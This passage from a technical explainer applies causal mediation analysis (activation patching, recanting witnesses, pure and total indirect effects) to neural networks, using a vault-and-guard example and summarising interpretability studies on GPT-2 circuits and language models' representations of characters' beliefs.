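Patching avoids this error because the researcher uses the same record in all four runs, so the hour stays the same. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022) argue similarly in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* that no hidden common cause can distort the measured effect of a network's inputs on its output, because the output depends only on those inputs. However, the choice of source night can still introduce context. If the quiet night in a pair is early and the theft is late, the activations that the researcher copies may carry information about the hour as well as the diamond.

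*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much context can matter. The researchers looked for the MLPs responsible for toxic replies in two small language models. A conversation's topic affects both the question and the chance of a toxic reply, so an MLP that responds to politics may appear to produce insults. The researchers sorted prompts into three topics, whose rates of toxic replies ranged from 6.6 to 8.7 percent in one of the models, and reweighted the data to remove the topic's influence. After this adjustment, responsibility for toxicity was spread over more of the MLPs.

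The experiments are preliminary. Three topics is a crude division, and Fotouhi and colleagues had not yet disabled the MLPs they identified to see whether toxicity fell. They also used ordinary runs instead of patching. They raise the same objection to activation patching, but in patching the topic can interfere only if the replacement changes it or the researcher compares different prompts.

### The world's graph and the network's graph

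The list of outcomes comes from the vault's causal graph, but the experiment runs on a network, which may do its calculations in another order.

In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) consider a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job. In the world, status affects income partly through education and job. In an ordinary network, the three inputs aren't connected to each other, so changing the status input doesn't change the education input, and all of status's effect on the prediction is direct. Reddy and colleagues prove that the network has a measurable indirect effect only if its designers add connections between the inputs. They base these connections on the causal graph of the world.

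Internal variables do have connections between them, so Z can affect the activations for the picture. But the network need not use those activations to predict the guard's answer. Let Z be 1 if the diamond is in place and L be 1 if a photograph of it covers the lens. The picture shows the diamond if either is 1, which we can write as max(Z, L). Here are two networks:

In series: picture = max(Z, L), R = 4 × picture − 2

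In parallel: picture = max(Z, L), R = 4 × max(Z, L) − 2

The network in series and the parallel network make the same predictions about every night. To predict the guard's answer, the parallel network works out a second time what he will see, and ignores the activations that carry the picture. If the researcher holds those activations fixed and sets Z to "gone", the network in series still predicts "yes" and the parallel network predicts "no". Z is a true world variable in both. Training on predictions alone does not favor either arrangement.

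A large direct effect could therefore also have an explanation other than a shortcut or a wrong label. A comparison derived for the vault can distinguish these explanations. The researcher starts from a record in which a photograph covers the lens and the diamond is still in place, then sets Z to "gone" in that record instead of freezing the picture's activations.

| What Z stands for | Quiet night, no change | Quiet night, Z set to "gone", picture's activations held | Photograph night, Z set to "gone" |
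|---|---|---|---|
| World, network in series | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| World, parallel network | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| World, network with a shortcut worth 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture of world and belief | 2 | −2 | −2 |

With the activations held, the world variable in the parallel network looks exactly like a mixture of world and belief, but the two differ on the photograph night. The photograph keeps the diamond on the screen, and the parallel network takes the photograph into account both times it works out the picture, so the predicted answer stays "yes". The mixture produces a "no" despite the photograph because it changes the guard's belief directly. As before, the predicted scale reading should fall to zero in the same run.

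A network could also work out the guard's answer first and use it to guess the picture. Holding the picture fixed would then have no effect on the answer, so the direct effect would equal the total effect.

### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of the claim that a sufficiently good model must get the causal graph right. The result applies to an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on its environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting its value, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, and after every random mixture of them, its decisions reveal the full causal graph of everything that affects the payoff, along with the probabilities.

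The proof works by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on the guard's answer and wins a point if it is right. When the screen shows an empty pedestal, the guard says "no" with some probability p, which a tester wants to learn. The tester offers a lottery in which, with probability q, the night is one when the screen shows an empty pedestal, and otherwise someone has made sure that the guard says "yes". The chance of a "no" is then pq, so the best bet switches from "no" to "yes" when pq falls to one half. If the agent switches at q = 5/7, p must be 0.7. The numbers come from a worked example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), adapted here to the vault.

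If the guard says "no" with probability 0.1 when the screen shows the diamond, as measured by a similar lottery, the picture affects his answer. If p stays the same when the tester holds the picture fixed and changes only the diamond, no arrow runs directly from the diamond to the answer. An agent that always bets well must therefore have learned, in some form, that the diamond influences the guard only through what he perceives.

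The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including the lens, and a model trained only on nights when the camera worked may not. Richens and Everitt stress that no agent can learn causal relations that its training data leaves undetermined. When the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the recovered probabilities are slightly off, and weak arrows may be impossible to detect. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, and it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its surroundings. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this last restriction, which would matter for a vault that locks its doors according to the forecast. (The algorithm in their shorter paper doesn't recover the probabilities of variables that the decision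 affects directly, such as the lock.)

All of this concerns which causes in the world the agent's decisions take into account. The proofs use only those decisions, and the series and parallel networks would place the same bets in every lottery. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which doesn't specify how the agent computes the policy. So the theorems give some reason to expect a very robust model to contain a world variable, but no reason to expect the predicted answer to depend on that variable through the activations for the picture.

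Evidence about the inside of a network has to come from experiments. Richens and Everitt mention one on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data. This is good evidence that the network uses the record, but it doesn't show the order of the later steps.

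### Accurate predictions from the wrong causes

Most models are less robust than the theorems require, and low prediction error on familiar data is much weaker evidence about causes than that robustness would be. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) tested this with models that predict how a simulated system will respond to an action. They saved the simulator's state and ran it twice from there, once with the action and once without, so any difference was an effect of the action.

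In one system, six objects form a ring and a disturbance passes from each to the next. The models had to learn which object affects which from the order in which the objects responded. The researchers varied how many steps the disturbance travelled between observations. They scored the learned causal arrows with F1, which is 1 if the model finds every real arrow and no false ones.

| Steps between observations | F1 for the arrows |
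|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 0.337 |

The prediction error stayed between 0.0103 and 0.0105 throughout. With two steps between observations, a chain in which A affects B and B affects C produces the same data as a fork in which A affects both B and C. The models could still learn which objects a disturbance eventually reaches, with scores of at least 0.894, but not the route it takes.

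The vault also has either a chain, where the diamond affects the picture and the picture affects the answer, or a fork, where the diamond affects both separately. A model that learns from records listing the theft, the picture and the guard's answer together at the end of each night may predict all three very well without having learned which structure is right.

In another simulation, an agent pushes a block while irrelevant variables change in the background. The predicted effect of the agent's actions on those variables was about 9,000 times as strong in an ordinary model as in a model with learned controls on which variables could influence each other. But the two models' prediction errors differed by at most 2 percent.

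Wrong choices of pathway do sometimes show up as higher prediction error. Resani and Shi also tried forcing a model to choose a single variable through which each action would enter. It chose an irrelevant variable every time, and its prediction error was 0.0087, compared with 0.0034 for a model that had been shown the immediate effects of actions and almost always chose correctly. A model with no mechanism for choosing an entry point had the lowest error, 0.0027. The ring and the pushing task are better evidence that wrong causes can go unnoticed.

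### Testing an assumed graph

A researcher can test her assumed graph directly against the network. In Geiger and colleagues' theory, she first assigns each variable in the graph a set of activations and a rule for translating those activations into values such as "diamond" or "empty pedestal". She may leave some activations unassigned. The graph is a correct simplification of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the graph.

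Researchers usually use an interchange intervention, which is activation patching carried out on the network and the graph together. In the earlier example, suppose a researcher overlooks the alarm and assumes that R = 3C. This equation is correct on a quiet night, when R is 3, and after a theft, when R is 0. She then takes the quiet night as the base and copies values from the theft.

| Copied from the theft | R in the network | R if only the picture matters | R if picture and alarm matter |
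|---|---|---|---|
| picture | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z, with the picture held | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Z, with picture and alarm held | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The interventions expose the missing alarm, which the two ordinary nights could not.

The graph can be right even when there is a mismatch, because the researcher may have assigned the wrong activations to its variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It stores the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each hidden number mixes the two, and patching one hidden number doesn't have the same effect as changing either input alone. Rotating the numbers back makes the graph fit exactly.

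A match is less conclusive. Researchers usually report how often the network and the graph agree over many interventions, and this figure depends on how they measure agreement and which interventions they try. If they compare only the favoured answers, the shortcut that lowers R from 2 to 0.5 will never count against the graph, since the guard's predicted answer is "yes" both times. If a stronger shortcut reverses the answer on one tested pair in a hundred, the graph will still score 99 percent. Geiger and colleagues mention an older measure that takes the largest disagreement instead of an average, which is better suited to testing whether Z has any separate route. Researchers can also miss a route through the leftover activations if those activations hardly vary on the nights tested.

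More than one graph can match the same network, as with the network that finds the larger of two numbers. A match also doesn't show whether the network is right about guards. If the network has learned a shortcut, a graph with an extra arrow for the shortcut will fit it better than the vault's own graph.

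## When does one route's share have a definite value?

Even a correct causal graph may not be enough to divide an effect between two routes, because both may pass through the same variable. Take the theft that makes the power drop for both the guard's screen and his desk lamp. Z is the diamond, L is the power supply, W is the picture on the screen and R is the guard's predicted answer. If the researcher has left the lamp out of W, its effect on the guard appears in the graph as an arrow from L to R:

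Z → L → W → R

L → R

To isolate the effect through the screen, the screen has to dim while the lamp burns as steadily as on a quiet night. The power supply must therefore send its changed value to W and its base value to R:

Effect through the screen = R(L(z0), W(L(z1))) − R(L(z0), W(L(z0)))

This double role makes L a recanting witness, named after a witness in court who tells one story and then takes it back.

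### Two towns that no trial can tell apart

The trial of workshops for unemployed people has the same difficulty, because confidence can help people find jobs and also improve their mental health directly. The example of two invented towns, Easton and Weston, shows why a trial can't isolate the route from confidence through jobs to mental health.

In both towns, reading the booklet would leave half of the people confident, and so would attending the workshops. Confident people find jobs and the others don't. People feel well only if they have both confidence and a job. In Easton, the same people would be confident either way. In Weston, everyone who would be confident after the booklet would be unsure after the workshops, and vice versa.

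Now suppose that everyone keeps the confidence that goes with the booklet, but has the job they would have found after the workshops.

| Town | Well with the booklet | Well with the booklet's confidence and the workshops' job | Effect of this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Weston | 50% | 0% | −50 points |

A trial that assigns booklets and workshops at random has the same result in both towns, with half of each group confident, employed and well. Even if someone could assign confidence and jobs at random, that wouldn't tell the towns apart either, because in both towns people feel well exactly when they have confidence and a job. To tell the towns apart, someone would have to give the same person the booklet and, separately, the workshops, each time from the same starting point.

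In 2005, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl worked out when this problem arises. In the version that Robins and colleagues give, the effect along a chosen set of routes can't be recovered if a chosen route and an unchosen one leave Z by the same arrow. The route from workshops to confidence to jobs to mental health starts with the same arrow as the route from workshops to confidence to mental health, so ordinary data can't separate their effects. The route from workshops straight to jobs and then to mental health starts with a different arrow, so its effect can be recovered.

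Researchers need to adjust for confidence because it affects both jobs and mental health, but doing so also blocks the part of the effect that runs through confidence to jobs. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how to estimate the recoverable effect even if the recanting witness, here confidence, hasn't been measured, as long as two other measured variables carry enough information about it.

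### An assumption about two worlds

Without a recanting witness, a calculation from ordinary data still needs an assumption. Researchers estimate the average of R(z1, W(z0)) by combining two groups of patients:

Average of R(z1, W(z0)) = sum over w of (average R when Z = z1 and W = w) × (chance of w when Z = z0)

The averages of R come from treated patients and the chances of each w from untreated ones. The formula is correct if R(z1, w) is independent of W(z0) for every w. This means that the outcome a patient would have with the treatment and a given mediator value is unrelated to the mediator value the same patient would have without the treatment. Statisticians call this cross-world independence, because it relates a world with the treatment to a world without it.

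*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* gives an example in which the assumption fails without any recanting witness. Knee replacement may improve people's quality of life by helping them walk faster. A hypothetical gene damages natural knees, so its carriers walk slowly unless they have the operation. The same gene makes surgical scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life. So the people who would walk slowly without surgery would also suffer most from its scars.

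Measuring surgery, walking speed and quality of life would not reveal the problem. The gene affects quality of life only through walking speed in people who have not had surgery, and it doesn't affect walking speed in people who have. Robins and colleagues construct a similar case with a drug for river blindness, and show that even a trial that randomly assigned both the treatment and the mediator would not detect the problem. Steen and Vansteelandt conclude that no study design can guarantee that assumptions of this kind hold.

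An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the assumption. Suppose that half of the patients would walk at normal speed without surgery. After surgery, patients who walked at normal speed would have an 80 percent chance of a good quality of life, and those who walked slowly would have a 40 percent chance. We want to know what percentage would have a good quality of life if they had the surgery but kept the walking speed they would have had without it. Under cross-world independence, the answer is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 percent.

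Without the assumption, the answer depends on how the groups overlap. The 50 percent who would walk normally and the 80 percent who would do well at normal speed could overlap by anywhere from 30 to 50 percent of all patients. The other 50 percent could include none, some or all of the 40 percent who would do well walking slowly. The total is therefore between 30 and 90 percent, and studying more patients wouldn't narrow that range.

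### Changing part of the treatment

Robins and colleagues respond by asking about a treatment that somebody could give, such as the nicotine-free cigarette. That example is more complicated if there is a recanting witness, which here would be a variable L that smoking changes and that affects both blood pressure and the heart. Whether existing data on smokers and people who quit can predict the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes then depends on which substances act on L.

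| Substances that act on L | Can existing data predict the effect? |
|---|---|
| nicotine only | yes |
| the others only | yes, with a different formula |
| nicotine and the others | no |

These answers assume no hidden common causes. A trial with all four combinations of nicotine and the other substances could test which row is right.

Suppose tar is the only substance that acts on L. A cigarette without nicotine then leaves L at its value in smokers, whereas a cigarette without nicotine or tar leaves L at its value in nonsmokers. The two cigarettes may cause different numbers of heart attacks, and a researcher could reasonably call either one "smoking without the effect on blood pressure". The pure direct effect corresponds to neither, because it requires L to have the smoker's value when it affects the heart and the nonsmoker's value when it affects blood pressure, which no cigarette can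 achieve.

With this approach, a researcher can therefore get a definite value for the share of the harm that goes through blood pressure, but only if she specifies a particular cigarette.

### A random stand-in for the witness

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines another substitute, which the statistician Iván Díaz proposed in 2023. When a route requires the witness to have two values at once, his method replaces one of them with a "recanting twin", a value drawn at random from those that similar people have under a given treatment.

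In Easton and Weston, each person's job would still depend on their own confidence after either the booklet or the workshops, but their mental health would depend on the confidence of a random person who had read the booklet. A quarter of people would then feel well in either case, since half have a job and half of those draw a confident twin. The twin effect is therefore zero in both towns. It must be the same in both because trial data determine it, and the towns have identical trial data. But it doesn't reflect the 50-point drop in Weston.

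The twin effect of a route is always zero if the route affects nobody, so a nonzero value is evidence that the route exists. Its size and sign are less reliable. Le and colleagues simulated cases in which a route could help some people and harm others, and compared the twin effects with the effects they replace. In four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the two methods ranked the routes differently in 37.5 to 59.7 percent of settings. For the route through the witness and then the mediator, they gave different signs in 18.4 to 36.7 percent. These rates are weak evidence of how often such differences would occur in practice, because the researchers didn't base their settings on real cases.

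Disagreements about ranking became more frequent as the correlation between the witness's two values, L(z0) and L(z1), became more negative. Weston is the extreme case, with a correlation of −1. Researchers can't determine this correlation from medical data, but with a neural network they can check it by running the same record twice.

### What a network allows

Inside a network, the researcher can measure R(z1, W(z0)) for each record instead of combining averages from different groups, so she doesn't need to assume cross-world independence. She can also handle a recanting witness, L, by using path patching to send one value of L to the picture's activations and another to the answer.

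Suppose L is 1 when power is normal and 0 when it drops, W = L, and R = −2 + 2W + L + LW. The researcher starts from a quiet night.

| Power as the picture receives it | Power as the answer receives it | R |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 2 |
| dropped | normal | −1 |
| normal | dropped | 0 |
| dropped | dropped | −2 |

The route through the screen lowers R by 3 and the route through the lamp lowers it by 2, but together they lower it by only 4, so their interaction is +1. All four numbers are exact, so even knowing everything about the network doesn't settle which route the interaction belongs to.

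The numbers also depend on how the researcher divides the network into parts. In a simpler network, R = 2W + L − 2, where W is the brightness of the picture. She could describe the same network using D = W − L, the difference between the actual brightness and the brightness expected from the power supply. The equation then becomes R = 2D + 3L − 2.

| Held at its base value | Change in R when the power drops |
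|---|---|
| nothing | −3 |
| brightness, W | −1 |
| unexpected brightness, D | −3 |

A third of the effect bypasses W, but all of it bypasses D. Both descriptions reproduce the network's output perfectly, and a real network might store either quantity or some mixture of them, so the researcher needs other grounds for choosing which quantity to hold fixed. In the vault example, W is a good choice because the guard sees the screen's brightness and knows nothing about the power supply.

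She can also use the idea behind the nicotine-free cigarette. If Z consists of several activations, she can look for one part that later layers use only to predict the picture, and a second part that affects the answer only by other routes. Changing the second part alone would then give R(z1, W(z0)) without freezing anything. To test the split, she can check that changing the second part leaves the predicted picture unchanged, and that changing the first part leaves the answer unchanged when she holds the picture fixed. At most one of the parts may change L, so no split will work if all of Z acts through the power supply.

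Robins and colleagues describe a more general graph that gives every arrow out of the treatment its own component, but they warn that such components may have no real meaning. Path patching similarly gives each receiving part of the network its own copy of Z. It therefore always produces a number, even when no event in the vault could have the corresponding effect.

### A bypass around every component

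*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that recanting witnesses are everywhere in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information past every attention head and MLP. Information can also bypass a head through the other heads in its layer.

The experiments apply the four runs to single components, with Z as the whole prompt and W as the output of one head. As in the vault example, restoring that output measures the pure indirect effect, and corrupting it measures the total indirect effect. Researchers usually corrupt the output, so most published scores for components include an interaction that nobody has reported separately.

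Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on its size. Let δW be the change in the component's output and δB the change in everything that bypasses it. The later layers turn the sum of the two into R. Then

Interaction = δWᵀ H̄ δB

|Interaction| ≤ ‖δW‖ × ‖δB‖ × greatest curvature

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of R, averaged over all combinations of partial changes in W and in the bypass. The curvature is the size of the second-derivative matrix at a single point. If the later layers are linear over the range of these changes, the curvature and the interaction are both zero, however large the changes are.

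We can check the limit on the model from the theft in plain view, R = −2 + 3W + 0.5Z + ZW. W and Z each change by 1, and the ZW term gives a curvature of 1 everywhere, so the limit is 1. The interaction is also exactly 1.

The formula suggests that similar prompts should produce small interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all of a model's attention heads twice, once by pure indirect effect and once by total indirect effect. They computed the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

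| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a verb agree with its subject | singular or plural noun | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | the names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | an early year replaces the original | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
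| Mary and John | unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | an early year replaces the original | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Similarity matters, since changing only the kind of name replacement lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509 in the same model. It isn't the whole explanation, because the gender task also changes a single word and its correlation is only 0.603. The lowest correlations come from larger versions of GPT-2, which is discouraging for using single-component scores on modern models.

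The interaction is much rarer in the artificial transformers that researchers use to test their methods. A tool called Tracr compiles a program into a transformer's weights and keeps each of the program's variables in a separate part of the residual stream. Of 129 such transformers in a public benchmark, 99 had practically no interaction for any component or input that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method for measuring routes could therefore do very well on compiled models and still fail on trained ones.

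### How two scores can disagree about the same head

The task with Mary and John shows what the disagreement means for individual heads. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small as a circuit for this task and worked out roughly what each does. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effects on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt repeats a name and the other has unrelated names, none repeated. R is the right name's score minus the wrong name's.

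| Head | Usual role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | copies the right name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
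| L10H7 | favours the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

(L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.)

Restoring L9H9 in a run with unrelated names adds more than 2.5 points to the right name's lead. Corrupting it in a normal run removes less than a third of a point, because the rest of the network largely makes up for the loss. L9H6's effect even changes sign between the two measures, and the head ranks second of all 144 by pure effect but 142nd by total effect.

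L5H5 has the opposite pattern. It has a large effect in a normal run, but restoring it does almost nothing in a run where no name occurs twice, because the later heads that depend on it can't work as usual. A researcher who used only pure effects would judge L5H5 marginal to the circuit, while one who used only total effects would rank it second and L9H9 twelfth.

Using more similar prompts would reduce the disagreement, but it can also hide relevant components. When the names merely swap places, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same thing in each, and all four heads of L5H5's type drop out of the top 26. Similarly, pairing two nights in the vault that differ only in the diamond keeps the interaction small, but if a burglar enters on both nights, the comparison won't reveal a component that affects the answer only when it detects a burglar.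 The researcher should therefore repeat the test with pairs that differ in other ways.

### Components that back each other up

A backup component does little until another component fails. Suppose two heads, A and B, each carry the predicted picture, and the network computes R = 4 × max(A, B) − 2. On a quiet night, both heads have the value 1.

| Change | R before | R after |
|---|---|---|
| corrupt A on the quiet night | 2 | 2 |
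| corrupt B on the quiet night | 2 | 2 |
| corrupt both on the quiet night | 2 | −2 |
| restore A alone after a theft | −2 | 2 |

A researcher who looks for the picture's activations by corrupting one head at a time will find neither A nor B. She will leave both out of W, and their influence on the answer will look like a separate route. Restoring one head at a time would find both, but that method fails when the answer requires two heads together. She should therefore try both corrupting and restoring single heads, then test groups.

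Vaidvanathan and colleagues also define an interaction for every group of components. For a pair, it is the effect of corrupting both minus the sum of the effects of corrupting each alone. In the task about years, corrupting one MLP in GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and corrupting another lowered it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is corrupted, so scoring them separately understates their combined importance.

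The researchers who first mapped the circuit for Mary and John disabled the three main heads that copy the right name and looked for other heads that became important. They listed eight of these backup heads and described four of them as behaving like the main heads. The new measurements complicate this account. The table shows how many points the right name's lead drops when each head is corrupted.

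| Head | Main heads working | Main heads corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

L10H2 acts as a backup in the ordinary sense, and L11H2 goes from harming the right answer to helping it. Three of the four heads that resemble the main ones (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) matter about as much whether or not the main heads are working. All three have negative interactions with the rest of the network, which might have suggested that they were backups for the main heads. These results may differ from the earlier work partly because the earlier researchers replaced each head's output with an average over many prompts instead of the output from one paired prompt.

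To interpret the interaction between two components, a researcher needs to know their separate effects as well as the interaction's sign, because a positive interaction can arise in different ways. The interaction between L10H2 and the main heads is positive because L10H2 becomes more helpful without them. The interaction between L10H7 and L8H6 is positive because L10H7 becomes less harmful when L8H6 is corrupted. It normally harms the right answer by 1.25 points, but then by only 0.62.

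The effect of a large group of heads can even reverse when other heads are corrupted. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 points, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is working, since corrupting them alone lowered the lead by 1.44 points. Once the circuit is corrupted, they shift the prediction towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raises the lead by about 1.08 points.

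Checking every group is impossible in practice. Among 26 heads, there are about 67 million groups of two or more, and each has its own interaction. Researchers therefore need some idea of what the components do before choosing which groups to test. In the vault example, two sensible groups would be all the heads that carry the picture and all the heads that seem to carry the diamond's location by a route that bypasses the picture.

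### What a study should report

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as information about the network instead of trying to remove it. For a test of separate routes, this means publishing the average score from each of the four runs, along with the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction. Readers can calculate any version of the percentage from these numbers, which they couldn't recover from a percentage alone.

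The averages should be reported with their spread. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. With 1,000 pairs, the average can be precise and still describe few individual prompts well. A study of the vault should report the spread of each effect, including the interaction, across nights, because a separate route that opens only on some nights may hardly affect the average.

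The study should also state which activations counted as the picture and how the paired nights differed, since both choices can change the result. The replacement activations should come from actual runs. If a researcher instead freezes the picture at an average over many nights, as some earlier work did with heads, that value may not occur on any single night. The result is then not R(z1, W(z0)), and the four runs no longer divide the effect into the three parts.

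## What have experiments found about facts and beliefs in language models?

No one seems to have published the whole test, in which a researcher changes an internal variable and compares the effects on a predicted event and a predicted report while holding one of them fixed. The nearest experiments use short stories in which a character misses an event. Researchers ask a language model what the character believes, change some of the model's activations, and see whether the answer changes. The answer stands in for the predicted report, R, and the events of the story stand in for W and U.

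Psychologists invented stories like these to study children. In the best known, the Sally-Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, so Sally still believes it is where she left it.

### Steering a model toward a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories of this kind to look for beliefs in the attention heads of Mistral-7B. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers gave the model the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk," then trained probes on each head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

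Many heads predicted the truth accurately. Most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers scored over 80 percent. The researchers then shifted the activations of the best heads along the probes' directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed.

| Push | Right when the character sees the change | Right when the character misses it | Right in both versions |
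|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| toward "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| toward "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Pushing along the direction for the character's belief didn't help, although the direction came from heads whose probes were accurate. Pushing away from the truth worked better. This suggests that the facts of the story were affecting the answer even when the character couldn't know them. In the vault, that would be a separate route. But the push may instead have changed the model's prediction of what was in the pitcher. Zhu and colleagues didn't ask the model about the pitcher after pushing, so their results fit either explanation.

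Another problem with the last push is that it might simply make every character seem out of date, which would help with one version of each story and hurt with the other. On a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy from 47 to 74 percent when the character missed the change, but lowered it from 73 to 63 percent when the character saw it. The model got both versions right in 37 percent of stories without the push and 38 percent with it.

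Directions that Zhu and colleagues found with questions about belief also affected predictions of what characters would do. For characters who had missed the change, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30 to 40 percent, compared with 31 percent for a random direction. A belief variable should affect predictions of actions as well as answers about beliefs, so this is weak evidence that the directions represent something like belief. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, later work found that representations of belief are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

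### How a model finds what Bob believes

Prakash and colleagues traced the computation in much more detail. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes the rule that characters know only what they do or see, and an instruction to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Some versions also include sentences about who can see whom.

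The researchers drew on lists of 103 characters, 21 containers and 23 contents, and first tested which models could do the task. These are some of the results for models trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Accuracy without sentences about visibility | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 71.9% |
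| OLMo-2-32B | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 31.0% |

They studied only the three models that scored above 80 percent on both versions. Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

In Prakash and colleagues' account, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup. A question about Carla and the cup brings the same two labels to the end of the prompt. Attention heads match these with the copies at "coffee" and retrieve the drink's own label, "second drink". Later heads use that label to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

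The best evidence for the label "second drink" is that copying an activation from one run into another can produce an answer the model gives in neither original run. The researchers paired the story above with one in which Carla's sentence came first and both drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea". They copied the activation at the last token from the tea run into the coffee run. After layer 56, this changed the answer to "tea", because the copied activation already carried the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", because the activation carried the label "first drink" and the first drink in the coffee story is beer.

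### What freezing one step revealed

One of these experiments holds an intermediate step fixed, much as the vault test holds the picture fixed. The researchers patched the names of the characters and containers with activations from a story that introduced them in the opposite order. The model's answer usually stayed the same. When they repeated the patch and also froze the activations at the drinks, the answer changed to the other drink.

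This is because the labels affect the answer by two routes. The model stores them at the drinks, and it also uses them at the question to find the right drink. If both sets of labels change, they still match. In another experiment, the researchers changed the labels only at the drinks, and this also changed the answer.

| Labels in the question | Labels at the drinks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | coffee |
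| swapped | original | beer |
| original | swapped | beer |
| swapped | swapped | coffee |

If every patch works perfectly, and "coffee" scores 1 and "beer" scores 0, the total effect of swapping the labels is zero. The pure direct effect, with the labels at the drinks held fixed, is −1. The pure indirect effect is also −1, and the interaction of +2 cancels them both. These effects are calculated for this example, not taken from the experiments. A researcher who patched the names without freezing anything would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the model didn't use the labels.

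### Is the belief computed from the event?

As far as these experiments show, the model gets Bob's belief from its record of the event. It retrieves which drink was poured from the sentence describing the pouring. Information about who can see whom then determines whether the model can retrieve the drink Carla poured when the question is about Bob.

This visibility information also uses two matching copies. Patching the sentence about visibility stops working after layer 23, while patching the question works only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch works alone, but using both does. Prakash and colleagues think one copy stays at the sentence and the other moves to the question, so changing only one breaks the match. They are less sure what the match retrieves. It may be the label of the character whose actions Bob can see, since the model did worse when they stopped the visibility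 sentence from drawing on earlier sentences.

In the vault example, this arrangement would resemble the network in series. The model would work out what happened, then use that record to predict what the guard thinks. But in the restaurant stories, Bob is either right about a container or has no belief about it, so his beliefs never conflict with the facts. The experiments also didn't include a question about what the cup really contained, so it is unknown whether the patches would have changed the model's answer to that question too.

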